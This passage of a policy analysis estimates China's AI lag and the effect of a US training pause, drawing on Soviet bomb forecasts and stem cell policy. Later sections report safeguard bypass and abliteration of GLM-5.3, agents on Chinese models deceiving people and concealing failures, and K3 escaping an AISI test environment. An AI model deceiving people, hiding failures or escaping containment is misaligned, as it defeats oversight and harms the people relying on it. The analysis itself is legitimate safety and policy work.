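The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The analysts had expected the American lead to last about eight years, but it lasted just over four. Their forecasts had become more precise but less accurate over three years of further work. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

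The size of the error depends on which date counts as the forecast. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, written after the Soviet test, compares its date with the earliest date in the forecast, mid-1950, which was ten months too late. The forecast's most probable date was almost four years too late.

The analysts erred mainly because they underestimated Soviet access to uranium. The Soviet Union had no known high-grade ore, and the US and Britain had brought most foreign sources under their control and restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. The analysts assumed that these measures were working and that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviet program back. They did not know that Soviet miners were already using lower-grade deposits in the Ural Mountains.

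US analysts had evidence that the Soviet atomic program was larger than they thought. From late 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947, the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole US made three to five tons of calcium a year. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys more than the engineer, and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a project that large. They had also learned that the Soviet leadership was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947, according to a memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

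The analysts also based their estimate on the timetable of the American project. In June 1947, they believed that the Soviets had at most a small test reactor, like the one the US had built in December 1942. Assuming that the Soviets would then progress as fast as the Americans had, they calculated that a Soviet bomb was impossible before January 1950. But the Soviets knew that a bomb could work, had German specialists, and could read the detailed account of the American project that the US government had published in 1945.

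By July 1949, the analysts had better information but were focusing partly on the wrong type of reactor. A State Department note on that month's estimate reported definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, which some reactors need to produce plutonium. If the Soviets relied only on such reactors, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The note reported no sign that they had suitable graphite for the other main type of reactor, but did not rule that type out. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

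Soviet spies had also penetrated the American project. The National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets "a year or two." Without it, they would have tested their bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two to three years too late, so espionage explains at most half of the error. A 1948 British forecast of a Soviet bomb by January 1951 would have been about right.

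### What the Soviet case implies for estimates of China's lag

Like uranium in the 1940s, chips are a scarce input under export controls, and analysts use the supply to judge how far a rival can get. The Soviet case suggests that a rival may have more of the input than analysts know about and may need less of it than the leader did. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by more than a factor of five, and Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad.

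However, AI is much easier to observe than the Soviet bomb program was. The Soviets could hide almost everything until the test, whereas Chinese companies release a strong model every few months and often publish its weights, so outsiders can test the models and correct their estimates. AI also improves in many steps, while the analysts in 1949 were waiting for a single event. Estimates of China's present lag are therefore very unlikely to be wrong by four years, although the lag would be harder to measure if Chinese developers kept their best models secret.

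Forecasts of future progress deserve less confidence. If analysts overestimated the time China needed to catch up by the same proportion as they overestimated the first American nuclear lead, a gap forecast to last eight months would last about four. But rivals do not always catch up sooner than expected. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor when the US was ahead.

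### Other leads during the Cold War

The four-year lead in atomic bombs was long compared with several later ones. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the US followed less than four months later. A Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth in April 1961, ten months before the first American did. Both countries were already working on satellites and crewed spaceflight when the Soviet Union succeeded, just as American and Chinese developers are both working on AI now. A half-year lead in AI is not unusually short by this standard.

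The length of the US lead in hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, just as the US lead in AI depends on the benchmark. The US exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design nine months later, but did not test one that worked on the same principle as the American device until November 1955.

Countries with fewer resources took much longer. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, 19 years after the US. The atomic bomb, like frontier AI, required a very expensive industrial effort and scarce materials, which limited the number of countries that could build one. Unlike an atomic bomb, however, an open-weight AI model can be downloaded.

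None of these leaders paused work on the technology, so the dates show how quickly a rival can follow but not how much of its lead a leader would lose by pausing.

### The limits on stem cell funding in 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The work was controversial because obtaining the cells destroyed human embryos.

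In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cell lines to lines that already existed. A cell line is a stock of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money. The policy funded less research than scientists had expected, but it did not cut any existing federal funding, because the Clinton administration had invited grant applications in 2000 but never awarded any grants.

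An early study suggested that the US was falling behind in human embryonic stem cell research. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found 132 research papers from 1998 to 2004 that used or created these cells. From 2002, teams outside the US published significantly more of these papers than American teams did. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and the study called the gap "surmountable." But it did not compare stem cell research with another field, so it could not separate the effect of Bush's policy from the general spread of science to other countries.

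Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, addressed this problem. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how often later papers cited them each year, separating papers by American authors from papers by foreign ones. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields at about the same time, but Bush's policy restricted only one of them. The study then measured how far American stem cell research fell relative to foreign research, beyond any such change in RNA interference:

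| Period | US output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That is consistent with a full recovery but does not prove one.

The drop in 2001 came too early for the new policy to be the main cause. Bush announced the policy in August, and a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold, may have discouraged scientists. AI companies and their investors could likewise cut back while Congress was still debating a restriction.

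*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan et al., 2015) followed the field until 2010 and found no significant overall effect from US restrictions. The US accounted for 34% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as its share in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold et al., 2012) also found no decline in the US contribution.

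The studies disagree partly because Furman and colleagues counted every paper that cited the founding work, whereas Vakili and colleagues counted papers about the cells themselves. Furman and colleagues' result also depends on the field used for comparison. When they used other stem cell research instead of RNA interference, the only clear American decline was in 2002 and 2003. They consider other stem cell research a poor comparison, because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to animal or adult ones. Even Vakili and colleagues report a slow start in the US, so a temporary setback is more likely than either no effect or lasting damage.

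Bush's policy most directly targeted the creation of new cell lines, and this work suffered more than the field as a whole. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, found that the American share of this work fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while China, South Korea and the UK gained. The American share then rose to 27% in 2006–2008. The first two figures are imprecise because they come from only two and five American papers, respectively. Over the same years, the American share of research on how stem cells turn into other cells rose from 25% to 33%. American scientists seem to have moved toward work that the policy still supported, much as AI companies under a cap would put more effort into better methods and smaller runs.

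### Why American stem cell research recovered

Private money helped first. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Scientists who used this money for new cell lines had to keep the work physically separate from federally funded research, a separation that well-funded universities could afford. Furman and colleagues found that output from the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while output from other institutions recovered only partly.

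In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects, so state grants cannot explain why the recovery began in 2004, though they probably helped sustain it. States provided $250 million in 2007, and publications then rose in the states that had funded the field early and fell in those that never did.

American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not in the following years, while the number with only American authors fell much further. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 70% of American papers about creating new cell lines, compared with 37% of those on how the cells develop. These co-authors were often in countries with looser rules, such as Britain, Israel and China.

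The policy may also have encouraged foreign competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field called it a good area to enter because the US and some other countries were holding back. *The race is on* reports that American publication slowed relative to other countries in 2008–2010. But President Obama had lifted the funding limits in March 2009, so they are not an obvious cause of the later slowdown.

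### How far the stem cell case applies to AI training

The biggest difference is that Bush's policy limited federal funding and left private research alone, while a cap on training would forbid private companies to do the restricted work, whoever paid for it. State and private money kept stem cell research going, but it would not make banned training runs legal. A limit on federal funding would barely affect American AI developers, since they rely on private investment.

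Countries with stricter rules on stem cells are a better comparison. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, where laws or strong social norms held the research back. Together they produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. This suggests they did less than half as much of the restricted research as their general scientific strength would predict. Their scientists' own interests could explain part of this gap, but it is much larger and more persistent than the American gap.

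The comparison is also limited because stem cell research needed less money and equipment. A laboratory could study stem cells with a few million dollars and cells sent by mail. Two-thirds of the papers in Owen-Smith and McCormick's study used cells from a single institute in Wisconsin. A frontier training run needs a huge number of advanced chips, which makes it harder for a university, a state or a foreign partner to take over the work. But American companies could still train in data centers abroad unless the law covered training there.

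It is also harder to tell who is ahead in AI research than in stem cell research. Stem cell scientists published their results, so researchers could later use citations to estimate the setback. The leading American AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and the number of papers they publish would be a poor measure of what their models can do. Even for stem cell science, a 59% fall in citations can't be converted into a number of months by which the United States had fallen behind.

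The speed of the recovery matters most for a US lead in AI. Even the best-funded American universities needed about three years to get around the limit on stem cell funding, which left them free to use other money, and the country as a whole needed about six. If the US led by seven months and its progress stopped completely, China would catch up in seven to ten months. American AI companies would have to adapt several times faster than the stem cell scientists did to stay ahead.

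## When dangerous systems would appear abroad

If the US stopped its large training runs, China's best model would match the best American one in about seven to ten months. How much that matters for safety depends on what models at that level can do. Most of the concern is about three abilities: seriously helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking computer networks without human guidance, and doing most of the work of AI research. The third is a concern partly because people could lose control of the research. If AI systems built their own successors, each generation could arrive before anyone had properly checked the previous one.

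### Which abilities American models already have

American models have crossed the cyber threshold, at least for weakly defended targets. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit turns a software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI, which combined scores from about 15 cyber benchmarks, also judged the model a major advance in building exploits.

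The clearest independent marker is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI and CAISI later also used to test Kimi K3. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access to their networks, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation involving industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure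 shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The biological threshold is harder to judge. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could do this. Proof would be hard to get, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than producing one. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, still spoke of dangerous biological ability as something that would come "soon."

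AI systems do not yet do most AI research, even by Anthropic's own figures for Claude.

### Whether Chinese models have matched Mythos Preview

A restriction could not prevent abilities that American models already have, but it could change how soon other countries get them. If the US lead is seven months and between a quarter and half of China's progress depends on the US, a complete stop would give defenders at most about three extra months before China's best model matched today's best American one.

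China had already come close in cyber by the time Congress began debating a pause. Its K3 model came out 100 days after Mythos Preview. K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview finished it three times. Ten attempts are too few to show that K3 is worse from that difference alone, but K3's average of 17 steps was much closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's. UK AISI / CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had also finished the attack by then.

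Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, came closer to Mythos Preview at building exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wants tighter controls on China, which could give it a reason to make GLM-5.3 look capable, but it also has a commercial reason to show that its own model is better.

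GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. The security company Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. US government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models in cyber capabilities.

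Chinese models came out ahead in one later test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. But each application contained only 14 flaws, so DeepSeek led by only one. The test also included no Anthropic model.

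By December 2026, one Chinese model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and another had finished the same 32-step attack as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. These results do not show that any one Chinese model equaled Mythos Preview at both tasks.

GLM-5.3 also came out four to seven months before scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in general capability. A country can therefore acquire a particular dangerous ability well before its models are equally good overall.

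Better software around a model can make that date even earlier. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a hacking test of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with a score of 13. But when Booz Allen gave it a harness (software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task), Sonnet 5 rivaled Mythos, which had scored 80. The firm has not tested Chinese models with optimized harnesses, but it thinks fully capable combinations of the two probably exist already.

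### Abilities that no model has yet

A restriction could delay dangerous abilities that no model has reached yet. Suppose the danger begins 10 ECI points above today's best American model, which is about the gap between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Suppose also, as in the earlier examples, that the US leads by seven months, or 8.2 points, and that both countries gain 14 points a year. This is an illustration with round numbers, since nobody knows where the threshold lies.

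Without a restriction, the US needs 10/14 of a year, or about 9 months. China has to gain 18.2 points, which takes about 16 months.

If the US stops completely, China first has to reach parity, which takes the time given by the earlier formula. It then covers the last 10 points without an American model to follow, at its independent speed of a points a year:

China's arrival = time to parity + 10 / a

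If half of China's progress is independent, a is 7. Parity takes 9.7 months and the last 10 points take 17.1, for a total of about 27 months. If only a quarter is independent, the total is 12.9 + 34.3, or about 47 months. The same method gives dates for a US that only slows down:

| US speed after the restriction | US arrives | China, fully independent | China, three-quarters independent | China, half independent | China, a quarter independent |
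|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Half | 17 months | 16 months | 18 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| One-third | 26 months | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| Stopped | Not during the stop | 16 months | 19 months | 27 months | 47 months |

A complete US stop would delay the world's first dangerous system by at least seven months, from month 9 to month 16. If between a quarter and half of China's progress depends on the US, the delay would be about 11 to 18 months.

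The effect on the first dangerous system abroad is smaller and less certain. It is zero if China is fully independent and four to 11 months if its dependence is in that range. The 47-month figure requires more dependence than the efficiency estimates suggest. It also assumes that China's own speed stays the same for almost four years, though its chip supply could improve considerably in that time.

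The stop also means China gets the dangerous system first. A slowdown to half speed might avoid this. The US would then get the system one to three months before China if China's dependence is in the plausible range, but a month or two after China if China is fully independent. These margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions.

The further away the danger threshold is, the longer a US stop would delay China's arrival, provided that China really depends on American models. If half of China's progress were independent and the threshold were 3 points away, a stop would move China's arrival from month 10 to month 15. If the threshold were 30 points away, arrival would move from month 33 to month 61. Over five years, though, China's dependence would probably shrink.

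A temporary pause could have a much smaller effect. If the US stopped for a year and then resumed at its old speed, it would reach the threshold in month 21, after a fully independent China. But if American companies had kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, their first large run could add about 15 points at once. They might then cross the threshold soon after month 12 and still be first, and the pause would have delayed dangerous systems by only a few months.

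These calculations are least reliable if the dangerous ability is automated AI research, because progress might not stay steady once a country had it. Without a restriction, the US would have such a system about seven months before China and could quickly extend its lead in that time. If the US had stopped large training runs, China would have that opportunity instead.

### From first appearance to wide access

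A dangerous model usually exists for some time before many people can use it. In cyber, that took about half a year:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's employees can use a version of Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organizations |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights |

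Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Once one developer has reached an ability, others can usually reach it at falling cost, so keeping it secret permanently is unrealistic, but the buffer gives society time to prepare before it spreads. AISI similarly describes the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models in cyber as time for defenders to prepare.

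Anthropic's limited release shows how defenders can use the buffer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each flaw remains a danger until someone writes a fix and every company that uses the software installs it. Many small companies and public services will not have installed all the fixes within five months.

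Without a US restriction, American defenders in the worked example could use the dangerous model for seven months before China had one. If the US stopped, everyone would have more time to prepare, but they would have only existing models to help them find flaws and strengthen their systems. If China then built the new model and quickly released its weights, attackers and defenders would get it at almost the same time.

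The buffer is also less useful against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and much longer to give to everyone. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on better defenses because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

#### Open weights and weak safeguards

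Publishing a model's weights can end the buffer in a day. AISI notes that the developer then permanently loses the chance to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone changed the model. Fasano and other Anthropic researchers bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic also altered the model's weights through abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. Kumari reports that the altered model refused less often but still did most of its normal work.

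The same problem would apply to biology. In its July 2026 tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did. CAISI added that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, no matter how strong they are.

Low running costs make wide access more dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computation and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. At that cost, an attacker could try to exploit newly published flaws before most users had installed the fixes.

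The price per attempt can mislead, because a cheaper model may fail more often. According to AISI, a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but V4 Pro made less progress than the other models.

Criminals do not need the strongest models to cause harm. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

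#### Falling training costs

Even if nobody released the weights of a dangerous model, other countries could train their own once it took less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A country with 2,000 chips could manage about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is 1/125 as much. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year, it would fall to that level in 2.7 to 4.4 years. Several countries without a frontier developer would then have enough chips for the training run, although they would still need to know how to do it. Open weights could give them the same ability years earlier.

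#### Signs that China may release less

Chinese companies have begun to restrict their most dangerous models. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, by two weeks according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

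Others went further in the autumn. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship model private. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict overseas use of models that officials consider world-leading.

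If these changes last, a dangerous Chinese model could exist for months or years before people outside China had access to it. That would lengthen the buffer, but foreign governments might not know the buffer had begun. The changes would not affect models that are already public. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, says that removing offensive material from the training data makes misuse harder but not impossible.

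### A hazard or a shift of power

People who worry about a dangerous system abroad may fear an accident or an attack, or they may fear another country becoming more powerful. The two concerns lead to different judgments of the worked example.

If a system is dangerous no matter who builds it, the most important date is when the first one is built anywhere. Barnett and Scher see superintelligence this way, so they would value a US stop that delayed the first such system by 11 to 18 months, even if China then built it. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders have a similar fear about American companies. A system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably thinks an American developer under commercial pressure is more likely to build one than a Chinese developer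 is.

This argument is weaker if Chinese developers are less careful, because the same system could then be more dangerous in their hands. There is some evidence that they are less careful. Reuters identified at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not attack outside companies. American models did in 2026, so a system built in the US would not necessarily be safer.

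People who see AI mainly as a source of power care most about who has the system first and for how long. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, and that rivals might sabotage its development to prevent this. By this standard, the US stop has the worst result in the example, because it replaces seven months of American advantage with a Chinese advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in September, saying the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

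China could also gain power without building a dangerous system. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on them. It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it took years and cost billions of dollars. Such dependence comes from price and wide use, so a delay in the most capable models would not prevent it.

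Which concern matters more depends partly on what the AI system can do. Help with biological weapons is mostly a hazard, because it adds more to a terrorist group's abilities than to a major power's. Cyber ability is both a hazard and a source of power, since criminals and armed forces can use the same model.

Before the September talks, Chinese state television called in a post for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from technological competition. The two governments could probably do that for biological weapons. It would be much harder for automated AI research, because both fear losing control of the system that each would most want to have first.
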